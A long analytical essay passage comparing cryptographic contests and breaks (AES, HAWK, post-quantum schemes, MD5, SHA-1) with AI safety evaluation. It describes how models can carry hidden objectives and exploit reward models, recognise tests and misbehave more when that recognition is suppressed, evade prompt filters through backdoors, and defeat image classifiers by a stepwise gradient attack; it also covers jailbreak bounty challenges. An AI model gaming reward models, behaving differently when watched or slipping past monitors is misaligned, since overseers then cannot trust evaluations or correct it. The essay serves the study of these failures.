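Dickson also doubts that anyone can build a good enough model. To prove that a stretch of DNA is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate its effects on the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety.

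A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals made. Their examples included a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Such guarantees don't require simulating a human body. The reply is fair, but the narrower guarantee is worth less, because someone could design a pathogen that isn't on the list. Dickson's criticism is strongest against the hope of proving that an AI will do no harm, and weakest against proofs about the software around it. Those proofs have also become much easier to produce since 2024, because AI systems can now write many of them.

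In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose verifying only the AI's surroundings. In their example, an AI driving a car cannot control the steering or brakes directly. It sends commands to a separate controller, which passes on only those that a set of rules allows. Digital signatures prevent the AI from altering the rules or the controller's software. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds even if the AI is infinitely intelligent and wants to cause a catastrophe.

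The proof assumes that the AI runs on a separate device, that it cannot attack the hardware, and that humans can write rules that would keep everyone safe if fully enforced. The last assumption contains most of the alignment problem. It is harder to write a rule against giving subtly bad advice than one against driving into a wall.

The cryptographic part is also weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. This does not follow from a reduction, which shows only that an attacker would have to solve the underlying problem. For RSA, that problem is factoring, which already takes far less work than trying every key. An AI that was better at mathematics than any human might find an even faster way to factor.

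### What a filter cannot catch

Theorists have also used reductions to show that some defences can't work in general. Many companies protect a large model with a smaller filter that blocks harmful prompts. In 2025, Ball and colleagues proved a limit on this method. For any model and any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a modified version of the model that behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, and a source of malicious prompts that make this version produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones.

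The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to set but take a fixed number of steps to solve. The steps must be done one after another, so extra processors don't help. Cryptographers have had a candidate since 1996 and believe it is secure, but nobody has proved it, just as nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The theorem also assumes that the filter can't look inside the model. "Much faster" means that if the model takes t steps, the filter takes fewer than about t^ε, where ε is some constant below 1. If ε were one half and the model took 10^12 steps, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than about a million.

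The theorem concerns a modified model that somebody has built to misbehave. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from a course taught by one of the theorem's authors, warns that the result does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can be tricked. The Quanta Magazine headline, which stated that AI protections will always have holes, therefore claims more than the theorem shows. A company that trained its own model honestly might have a filter that works. But nobody can guarantee this for every model without examining what is inside, and people most need a filter when they can't examine or trust the model.

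Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived attacks in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, once seen as a theoretical curiosity, that thieves used to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a reason to take the result seriously, although many theoretical attacks, including the biclique attack on AES, have never become practical.

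The theorem would not apply if the filter were as powerful as the model. But such a filter would be expensive, and the developer would have to make sure it was aligned. A developer who could do that could use the filter in place of the model. Ball and colleagues make this point against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to guard AI agents with a separate AI that only explains and predicts.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check the model's answers instead of the prompts, which seem more promising because they can look for harmful content directly. The limit holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. But the theorem lets them choose the definition of harm along with the model, and they choose one that no efficient program can apply. Harm may be that hard to recognize in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of customers, one of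 their examples, but this is less likely for a plain recipe for a bomb. They conclude that an AI's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so safety can't come entirely from outside the model.

Debate also relies on a judge weaker than the systems being judged, but these theorems don't rule it out. A filter has to find the hidden harm by itself, whereas the judge of a debate has help from a second system that is as capable as the first. If neither system reveals the harm, the judge has no advantage over a filter.

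## Holding public competitions and inviting attack

The proof for counter mode assumes that nobody can tell AES from a random function, and no proof supports that assumption. Cryptographers believe it because many skilled people have attacked AES and published how far they got. NIST organised the first of those attacks through a public competition, and later used the same method to choose a hash function and a set of post-quantum schemes.

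### From open call to standard

NIST turned to a contest after a closed process had gone badly. In 1993 the US government announced Skipjack, a classified cipher inside a tamper-resistant chip, and a system that let officials recover keys with a court order. Five outside experts were allowed to examine the cipher and reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid (2021), who was responsible for developing AES at NIST, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that their review changed few minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the key-recovery system. Smid wonders whether a larger group of designers might have avoided the flaw.

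In September 1997 NIST called for ciphers that were unclassified, public and free of royalties, with 128-bit blocks and a choice of three key lengths. It judged them first on security and then on speed. According to NIST's *AES Development*, the agency accepted 15 designs in August 1998, took public comments until April 1999, and then cut the list to five. A second round of comments ran until May 2000. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published it as AES in November 2001.

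NIST had no money to pay for outside research, so it relied on reputation and rivalry to motivate researchers. A team could improve its own chances by breaking other teams' ciphers, and within a year cryptographers had publicly broken five of the 15. These attacks eliminated entries but didn't determine the winner. NIST chose Rijndael, although it judged that Rijndael had an adequate security margin and that Serpent, another finalist, had a high one. Its only complaints about Serpent concerned speed.

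The later contests were larger and slower. NIST opened the SHA-3 competition because of the attacks on older hash functions, and allowed 18 months for public review of the five finalists alone. NIST looked for several winners in the post-quantum process because it covered both signatures and ways to agree on a key.

| | AES | SHA-3 | Post-quantum schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | September 1997 | November 2007 | December 2016 |
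| Entries | 15 | 64 received, 51 accepted | 69 |
| Left in later rounds | 5 | 14, then 5 | 26, then 15 |
| Choice | Rijndael, October 2000 | Keccak, October 2012 | four schemes, July 2022 |
| Standard | November 2001 | August 2015 | the first in August 2024 |

### How often early survivors fell

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) collects the attacks on all 69 post-quantum entries. Many were broken right away. An attack on CFPKM ran faster than the designers' own software, and a computer took 20 minutes to break DAGS, whose designers had claimed 128 bits of security.

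The late breaks are more worrying. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a third-round finalist when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 how to recover a private key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, rested on an idea from 2011 that its supporters advertised as "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it, in about an hour on a laptop by Anthropic's account. The version of their paper that Bernstein quotes gives ten minutes on a single processor core. Others soon broke the largest version of SIKE, which was meant to withstand 2^256 operations, in 11 seconds.

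Bernstein counts an entry as broken if a published attack on its smallest version takes less work than finding an AES-128 key, and counts doubtful cases as unbroken. By that rule, attackers broke 21 of the 69 entries in the first round, leaving 48. By November 2023 they had broken 12 of those 48 as well, so at least a quarter of the designs that survived about a year of open attack were weak.

NIST's selection did not help remove weak designs. Of the 48 original designs that survived the first round, NIST took 28 into the second, and ten of those (36 percent) were later broken. Only two of the 20 it left out were later broken. Bernstein calculates that choosing at random would have done this badly less than 1 percent of the time. He suggests that NIST may have preferred fast schemes, which may be weaker, or that the designs it chose may have attracted more attackers.

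But the calculation treats each break as independent, and Bernstein warns that some were not. One line of attack broke four related schemes, and another broke a pair. If each group counts as a single scheme, NIST picked 24 designs, six of them weak, and passed over 20, two of them weak. A random choice would do that badly almost one time in five, so the evidence against NIST's judgement is weaker than it looks. The evidence against relying on early survival is much stronger. Designs chosen in later rounds held up better. By the end of 2023, Rainbow was the only one of the seven finalists that anyone had broken.

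### HAWK

In 2022 NIST called for more post-quantum signature schemes. One entry, HAWK, passed two rounds of expert review in two years, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the remaining candidates in May 2026. On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in 60 hours of work, at a cost of about $100,000.

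HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. It starts from a simple grid and disguises it with a secret transformation, which is the private key. Anyone who worked out how the disguised grid matches the simple one could forge signatures.

The attack uses a symmetry of the grid, a way of moving it onto itself, as a half turn does with a chessboard. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved that an attacker who knew a symmetry of the right kind could halve the size of the problem, but they left open whether an attacker could find one. Mythos Preview found that a simple change of sign in the underlying number system supplies such a symmetry, and that an attacker can recover it by looking for the shortest vector in a lattice computed from public information. For HAWK-512, the search takes place in 257 dimensions. Straznickas and Weis (2026) give the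 full argument in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*.

The estimated cost of finding a key fell as follows:

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version set as a challenge | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack halved the size of the lattice problem but reduced the number of bits of security by between 28 and 41 percent, so Anthropic's description of it as cutting HAWK's key strength in half fits only the lattice size. NIST's minimum is the number of operations needed to find an AES-128 key, which it put at 2^143 by this kind of count. Breaking HAWK-512 now takes 2^108 operations, which is below that minimum by a factor of about 34 billion. Nobody can carry out that many operations, so the break of the full scheme is theoretical, but on HAWK-256 the attack recovers a real key in a few hours on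 one server.

The Anthropic researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until both accepted the attack.

Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July, after confirming that the attack worked. Larger keys would restore its security, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size and speed. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that the team had pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far". He also said that three or four earlier attacks had come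 very close.

All the ingredients were in the published literature, and the model applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before. Daniël van Gent, who had developed much of the approach with Ludo Pulles, thought in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. According to Leiden University, a human reached similar results later the same week. This makes the model's achievement look smaller, but it should worry people who rely on expert review, because in two rounds of review nobody had taken that modest step against a serious candidate to become a standard.

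### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second result that day, an attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven, drew more attention than the first but matters less. The attacker builds an enormous table of intermediate results and searches it for a match. Earlier versions of the attack had to repeat one stage for all 256 values of an unknown byte. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for every value of that byte, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other ways to reduce the work, and the new attack is between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures.

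The attack is still far from practical. It modestly improves on work from 2013, and the speed-up is known only from analysis because nobody can run the full attack.

The model had to be pushed, because in early runs it found nothing and wrote that AES was too well studied for anything easy to remain. A researcher told it to look for original ideas, and over the next three days sent only three more substantive messages, each telling it not to hunt for easy results or change the target. The model came up with the main idea at the end of those three days. It completed the attack after about a week and a billion words and word-pieces of output. This attack also cost about $100,000.

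Two researchers then took nearly a month to confirm that the attack was correct. Anyone can test the HAWK-256 attack by running it on a fresh key, but if an attack is too large to run, somebody has to check the argument. Even a computer-checked proof helps only if a person has confirmed that it proves the right statement. Models can also produce convincing but wrong results, so people who can check ideas are becoming scarcer than the ideas themselves.

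A larger claim followed four months later. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, for some of the lattice problems behind two of the new standards. In theory, it beats every earlier method as the problems grow. A group of 21 cryptographers, several of whom had the results two weeks before publication, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest standard versions. The algorithm gains its advantage when the components get larger, but the standards reach higher security levels by adding more components of a fixed size. Anthropic nonetheless said it was less confident that lattices with this much structure would remain secure in the long run.

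### When survival counts as evidence

A design builds a record of surviving attacks only while it stays unchanged. NIST lets teams amend their designs between rounds, as it did again for the nine signature schemes in 2026. An amendment can fix a known fault while adding parts that nobody has attacked. Picnic's designers replaced their signature scheme after attackers broke it in the first round, so Bernstein treated the new version as a new entry. HAWK's designers had also changed the assumption behind their scheme once, after an earlier symmetry broke it.

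Attacks also have to be easy to check, or a design can survive because nobody has had time to confirm the attack that breaks it. Contests help by fixing the security target in advance and publishing small versions of designs as challenges, such as HAWK-256.

A competition needs skilled attackers who want to win. There are few such people, and a contest with 69 entries spreads them thinly. Even when AES was down to five finalists, a group of European cryptographers complained that the effort had been very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM spent on DES. A scheme that looks dull or unlikely to win may survive because nobody tried to break it.

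It is hard to say how much time is enough. The idea behind SIKE lasted 11 years, and the designer's estimate of MD5's resistance to collisions lasted 12. AI models have now made some of those years weaker evidence of security, because ten years of occasional human attention may amount to less scrutiny than a few hundred thousand dollars of computing can buy. But a scheme that survives both human and AI scrutiny deserves more trust than any earlier scheme did. Now is a good time to find out which schemes survive, because most organisations have not finished moving to post-quantum schemes.

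### Contests for aligned models

The auditing game comes closest to a cryptographic challenge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a goal they had chosen. RLHF trains a language model to give answers that score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly. The researchers used invented documents to teach their model a list of mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes, and found that it also exploited others on the list.

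Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

This game had a fixed target, a known answer and skilled teams, but the teams had only days, and one model is a tiny sample. Many such games could establish how often auditors catch a planted objective, and therefore how much a clean audit should reassure people. Suppose one model in ten had a hidden objective, and auditors caught three-quarters of those objectives and never raised a false alarm. A clean audit would then lower the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 10 percent to about 2.7 percent. This estimate holds only if accidental objectives are as easy to find as planted ones.

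Companies have also invited the public to attack their safeguards. In Anthropic's first large challenge, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to everyone, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it over about a week. Four of them got through all eight levels, and one of those four used the same method on every level.

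Three thousand hours without a successful attack is limited reassurance, given that the designers of Twofish spent more than 1,000 hours analysing their own cipher before the contest had properly begun. The two challenges also tested different systems, so the result of the first does not show that the second system was secure. Still, the challenges had a prize, a stated target and a rough way to judge success, which is more than most safety claims have. They tested whether outsiders could extract dangerous answers, so they provide no evidence about whether a model has hidden goals. In machine learning, the longest record of such contests concerns defences for image classifiers, most of which attackers broke soon after publication.

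Outside testing of new models is broader but takes place under worse conditions. Before a release, companies often give access to government institutes and to small organisations such as Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models scheme against their developers. These testers are skilled, but the company usually decides what they can see and for how long. Many can only send prompts, like the team that failed in the auditing game. They also depend on the company's goodwill for access to the next model, whereas an entrant in the AES contest gained by exposing flaws in a rival's design. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to the AES arrangement in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results.

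### Targets that change and notice

AES has stayed the same since 2001, so every failed attack since then is still evidence of its security. AI companies replace their models within months. When Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, the model that found it already had a successor, Mythos 5. Evidence about the old model applies to the new one only if the two are alike in the relevant ways, and a more capable model may not be.

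One response would be to make the training method the target. A contest could fix a method and a set of small open models, let teams apply the method, and give attackers several years to find cases where it produces bad behaviour. This would resemble the study of ciphers with fewer rounds. But a cipher with seven rounds is easier to attack than the same cipher with ten, so it is a harder test of the design. Nobody can say the same of small models, which are probably an easier test of an alignment method than large ones because they are less able to deceive anyone.

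The other obstacle has no counterpart in cryptography. AES computes the same output whether a customer or a codebreaker is using it, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one test and one real record, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

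This is the guessing game from encryption with the roles changed. The tester needs the model to guess no better than chance. The tests had already failed that standard in 2025, and models have become more capable since.

The problem has already deprived developers of evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research received an early version of the model less than two weeks before release. Apollo saw no clear case of serious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence of alignment or misalignment. Better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

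A model that detects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal features associated with this detection in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in certain tests, so its good behaviour in those tests depended partly on detecting them. Bad behaviour in a test is still worth knowing about, although a model might also misbehave because it predicts no real consequences.

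Testers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of ordinary use. This should work fairly well for chatbots and coding assistants, which produce huge numbers of them. It will work less well for situations in which a model could seize real power, because hardly any records of those situations exist.

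## How defences against adversarial examples were broken

Machine learning researchers have already applied cryptography's routine of proposing and attacking designs to a problem much smaller than alignment. Since 2013 they have known that slightly altering a picture can make an image classifier give almost any answer. Carlini, who later helped to find the attack on seven-round AES, counts more than 9,000 papers on these adversarial examples in about ten years. Many proposed defences, most of which attackers soon broke.

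### How gradient descent finds an adversarial example

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labels correctly with 88 percent confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the same classifier labels it as guacamole with 99 percent confidence.

Developers train a classifier by gradient descent. They measure how wrong its answers are with a number called the loss, calculate how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and nudge all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. An attacker does the same calculation but leaves the parameters alone and changes the picture:

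1. Calculate how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
2. Move every value a small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved too far from the original. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual limit is 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat, often hundreds of times, until the network gives a wrong answer.

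This works because thousands of tiny effects add up. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that moving any one of them by one step changes the network's score for the right answer by 0.01. An attacker who moves every value 8 steps in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by about 246. Moving each value 8 steps up or down at random would typically change the score by about 4, because most of the effects would cancel.

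Researchers report a defence's robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly under attack. A better attack can only lower this figure. Carlini, who came from computer security, was surprised at how easy such attacks are to run. People have to find bugs in ordinary software one by one, but anyone who can train a network can also attack it, so testing a defence should have been simple.

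### Ten detectors

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector. An attacker who knew everything about a detector could get past any of the ten. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

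One team had trained a network to put adversarial examples in a separate category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of those from an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, and their changes to the images were only 10 percent larger on average.

Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between natural and altered images of digits. The difference came from the border, where natural images are almost always blank and the attack had left faint marks. Colour photographs showed no such difference.

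The most successful of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and rejected any picture for which the network's answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, because the detector still caught 60 percent of their pictures. They then looked for changes that would fool many randomised versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly good. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one they had not completely broken, since it forced an attacker to make changes about five times larger on colour pictures, though people still couldn't see them.

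### Nine defences from one conference

The next year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted. All nine were meant to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obscured gradients, which disrupted the attacker's calculation without removing the adversarial examples.

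A defence can deny an attacker a useful gradient simply by rounding every pixel value before classifying the picture. A tiny change then usually makes no difference to the answer, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the picture, although somewhat larger changes would still fool the network. The attacker can get around this by running the defence as normal but leaving out the rounding when calculating the gradient. Against a defence that uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

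With techniques like these, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. One team had considered an attack over many of its defence's random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

Another defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers combined this encoding with adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. They reported a robust accuracy of 80 percent on CIFAR-10, which the new attack cut to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone, one of the two defences that didn't obscure gradients, still achieved 47 percent under attack. Adding the encoding had made the network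 less secure because it weakened the attack used during training.

### Rules for testing a defence

These teams had mostly tested their defences with existing attacks designed to beat earlier defences. That is like testing a new cipher only with the attacks that broke DES. A proper test needs an adaptive attack, one built for that defence by someone who knows how it works.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned the lesson into rules familiar from cryptography. The designers of a defence should state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and assume that the attacker knows the whole method. They should then try as hard as they can to break it. Attackers must also respect the stated limits. If the designers claim only that their defence resists changes below a certain size, fooling it with larger changes is useful research but does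 not count as breaking the defence.

Some results show that the attack is faulty, and so is no evidence for the defence:

- Many small steps do worse than a single large one.
- An attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can.
- Allowing much larger changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit. Such an attacker could turn every picture plain grey, and no classifier could then do better than guessing.

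Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from three leading conferences. In most cases, the attack left the defended model no more robust than a baseline model without the defence. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported on every one they picked.

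Many of the designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had worked against someone else's, without reworking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with existing techniques, but no single attack would have worked against every one, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That may no longer be true, now that AI models can devise new attacks on ciphers with little human help.

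### A minus sign

In his talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence from a top computer security conference in 2024. The defended classifier got 92 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a sample, accuracy rose to 100 percent. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was probably going in the wrong direction. He reversed it by adding a minus sign, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

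He didn't name the defence, but it was almost certainly Sabre. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that the same trick reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 4 percent. Sabre's designers had reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11 percent of the time, against 29 percent for the best earlier defence. Carlini removed an unnecessary piece of code that was hiding the gradient, and robust accuracy dropped to zero. The designers then added a rounding step that their paper had not mentioned, and Carlini bypassed it. They released a third version that rounded in a different place, and he broke that by disabling one line during the attack. The fourth version had no rounding, and it was the one he broke with the minus sign.

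The designers replied that they had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each picture. Designing a new attack was, in their view, outside the scope of their paper. Expert reviewers had thus missed a mistake that Carlini and Wagner had described seven years earlier, in 2017. It was not hard to spot, since GPT-4 picked out two suspicious results when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and directed it to parts of the paper. One was an accuracy of about 93 percent against an attacker who could have turned every picture grey.

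### The best defences today

Adversarial training is still the basis of the best defences. The standard leaderboard, *RobustBench*, tests them with a fixed set of four attacks and invites outsiders to try adaptive ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28 percent of pictures correctly under attack. An attacker who tried four different pictures would fool it at least once about 68 percent of the time. The model classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier.

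Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. Defended models on the leaderboard average 32 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The average is still only 47 percent on ImageNet, where the attacker may change each pixel half as much.

The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is well above the 47 percent of 2018, but most of the improvement came early. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record only from about 71 percent to 74.

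### Why AES lasted and these defences didn't

Carlini's 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, compared this record with cryptography's. They described AES, which took less than six years of work, as "basically perfect", whereas more than six years of work on adversarial examples had produced defences that undergraduates could break.

The comparison is a little unfair because the six years cover the AES competition but not the decades of work before it. Carlini himself says in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that people spent 20 to 30 years breaking ciphers and learning from the results. AES became a standard 24 years after DES, whereas research on adversarial examples in neural networks is only about 13 years old.

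Bruce Schneier's essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* suggests that machine learning security is just a young field. It reminds him of cryptanalysis in the 1990s, when attacks came easily and new designs soon fell, before the science settled down. He expects machine learning security to improve in the same way, though he calls today's systems a "sloppy misunderstood mess" with nothing like the mathematical basis of cryptography. The lack of that basis weakens his prediction. By about 1990, 13 years after DES, cryptographers had published differential cryptanalysis, which later led to the count of 25 active S-boxes in AES. For classifiers, randomised smoothing gives guarantees only against very small changes to the input.

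A more obvious difference is that AES has a secret key, while researchers usually give attackers all of a classifier's parameters. But keeping the parameters secret doesn't help much. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one defended network on separate data, attacked the copy, and found that 98 percent of the resulting pictures also fooled the original.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret, provided the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by sending queries. Fresh randomness meets both conditions, and the most successful of the ten detectors used it, so secrets may help somewhat. But a secret can't protect a classifier the way a key protects a cipher, because a classifier has to recognise a cat in anybody's photograph, while a cipher may treat people with the key differently from everyone else.

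Poor testing explains why so many published defences were worthless. In the AES competition, teams gained by breaking their rivals' ciphers, but the designers of these defences mostly tested their own work. Carlini points out that reviewers also find near-perfect results more exciting than small improvements. Better testing, however, would only have kept the bad defences from being published. Poor testing doesn't explain why adversarial training, which people have tested heavily and which works as described, is still stuck at about 75 percent.

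The best explanation is that classifiers have a harder goal than ciphers. A cipher only has to be secure, as Carlini says in the interview, whereas a classifier has to be useful first. The designers of AES could choose any scrambling function that the key's owner could reverse. A classifier has to agree with human judgement about what a picture shows, which nobody can write down as a formula.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured how far a network's concept of a class differs from the human one. Pictures generated so that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier confidently placed them in a given class, such as cats, varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Real photographs of one class varied in only about 20. The network classifies so much of the space of possible pictures as cats that almost any picture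 is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with fewer of these dimensions were more robust, as this account predicts, but even the most robust had far more than the human concept.

A cipher is also easier to strengthen than a classifier, because each added round multiplies the attacker's difficulty. Weak defences for classifiers don't combine this way. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several detectors together were not much harder to fool than one, since an attacker can search for a picture that gets past them all.

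Making the networks bigger isn't a practical answer either. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that, with current methods, training a CIFAR-10 classifier to match people would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips. They also found that people would score only about 90 percent, because roughly one attacked picture in ten no longer matches its label. The benchmark therefore exaggerates the problem a little, since the best model is about 25 points short of a perfect score but only about 15 short of human performance.

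### Does alignment contain this problem?

Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose a problem that doesn't require solving adversarial examples, telling them that otherwise "you're going to lose". He suspects that language models may be easier to defend than image classifiers, because an attacker has far fewer options with text than with thousands of continuous pixel values. But language models are much harder to test, partly because nobody has an exact definition of harm. He can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and he doubts that anyone can do this for a language model. In 2025, researchers who tailored their attacks to each defence defeated most of the twelve language-model defences they tested.

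The safety research organisation FAR AI argues that many alignment proposals do have this problem, because they use one AI system to train or check another. In RLHF, for example, the main model is trained to get higher scores from a reward model, which is much like an attacker's search for a picture that fools a classifier. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training will tend to push the main model towards them. Reward models are known to score some gibberish highly, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its earlier behaviour. FAR AI also considers proposals like debate to be at high risk when the judge is a trained model.

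FAR AI has evidence against relying on more capable systems to be robust without special effort. Its researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, and training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Not every weakness of this kind matters for alignment. Carlini studies attacks because they reveal the worst case: if a determined attacker can't make a model misbehave, bad luck won't either. But an attacker may be able to cause a failure that would practically never occur by chance. As with the one-kilobyte program in Yudkowsky's dialogue, such a failure is dangerous only if something searches for it, whether that is an outside attacker, the training process or the model itself.

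FAR AI rates this risk as lower when a model learns by imitating people, or when developers use a second system only to inspect the finished model, since training then doesn't reward the model for fooling the inspector. It recommends keeping the two systems as separate as possible and using several different kinds of check. But a company will be reluctant to scrap an expensive model over one failed inspection, and retraining the model until it passes restarts the search for a way past the inspector.

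## Estimating the time between a theoretical break and a practical one

Companies were slow to give up the hash function MD5, just as an AI company would be slow to scrap an expensive model over one failed inspection. The early attacks threatened nobody, and replacing MD5 was a lot of work. Cryptographers improved the attacks over 15 years, mostly in published papers, until they could forge a document that every web browser trusted. Much the same happened with SHA-1 about a decade later.

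### Two hash functions, step by step

Both functions read a message in 512-bit blocks. Each keeps an internal state that starts at a fixed value, and a compression function mixes every block into that state. The state after the last block is the hash.

| Function | Year | Result | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1993 | Two starting values that give the same result for the same block | 4 minutes on a PC |
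| MD5 | 1996 | Collision in the compression function, from a starting value MD5 doesn't use | 10 hours on a PC |
| MD5 | 2004 | First collisions in the full function | about 2^40 |
| MD5 | 2008 | Forged certificate authority | about 2^49, a day or two on 200 PlayStation 3s |
| MD5 | 2012 | Forged certificate found in the Flame malware | unpublished, probably similar |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | Attack on the full function, on paper | 2^69 instead of 2^80 |
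| SHA-1 | 2015 | Collision in the compression function, from a starting value SHA-1 doesn't use | about 2^57, ten days on 64 graphics cards |
| SHA-1 | 2017 | First collision in the full function | about 2^63 |
| SHA-1 | 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | about 2^63, or $45,000 of rented computing |
| SHA-1 | 2030 | NIST's deadline for retiring it | |

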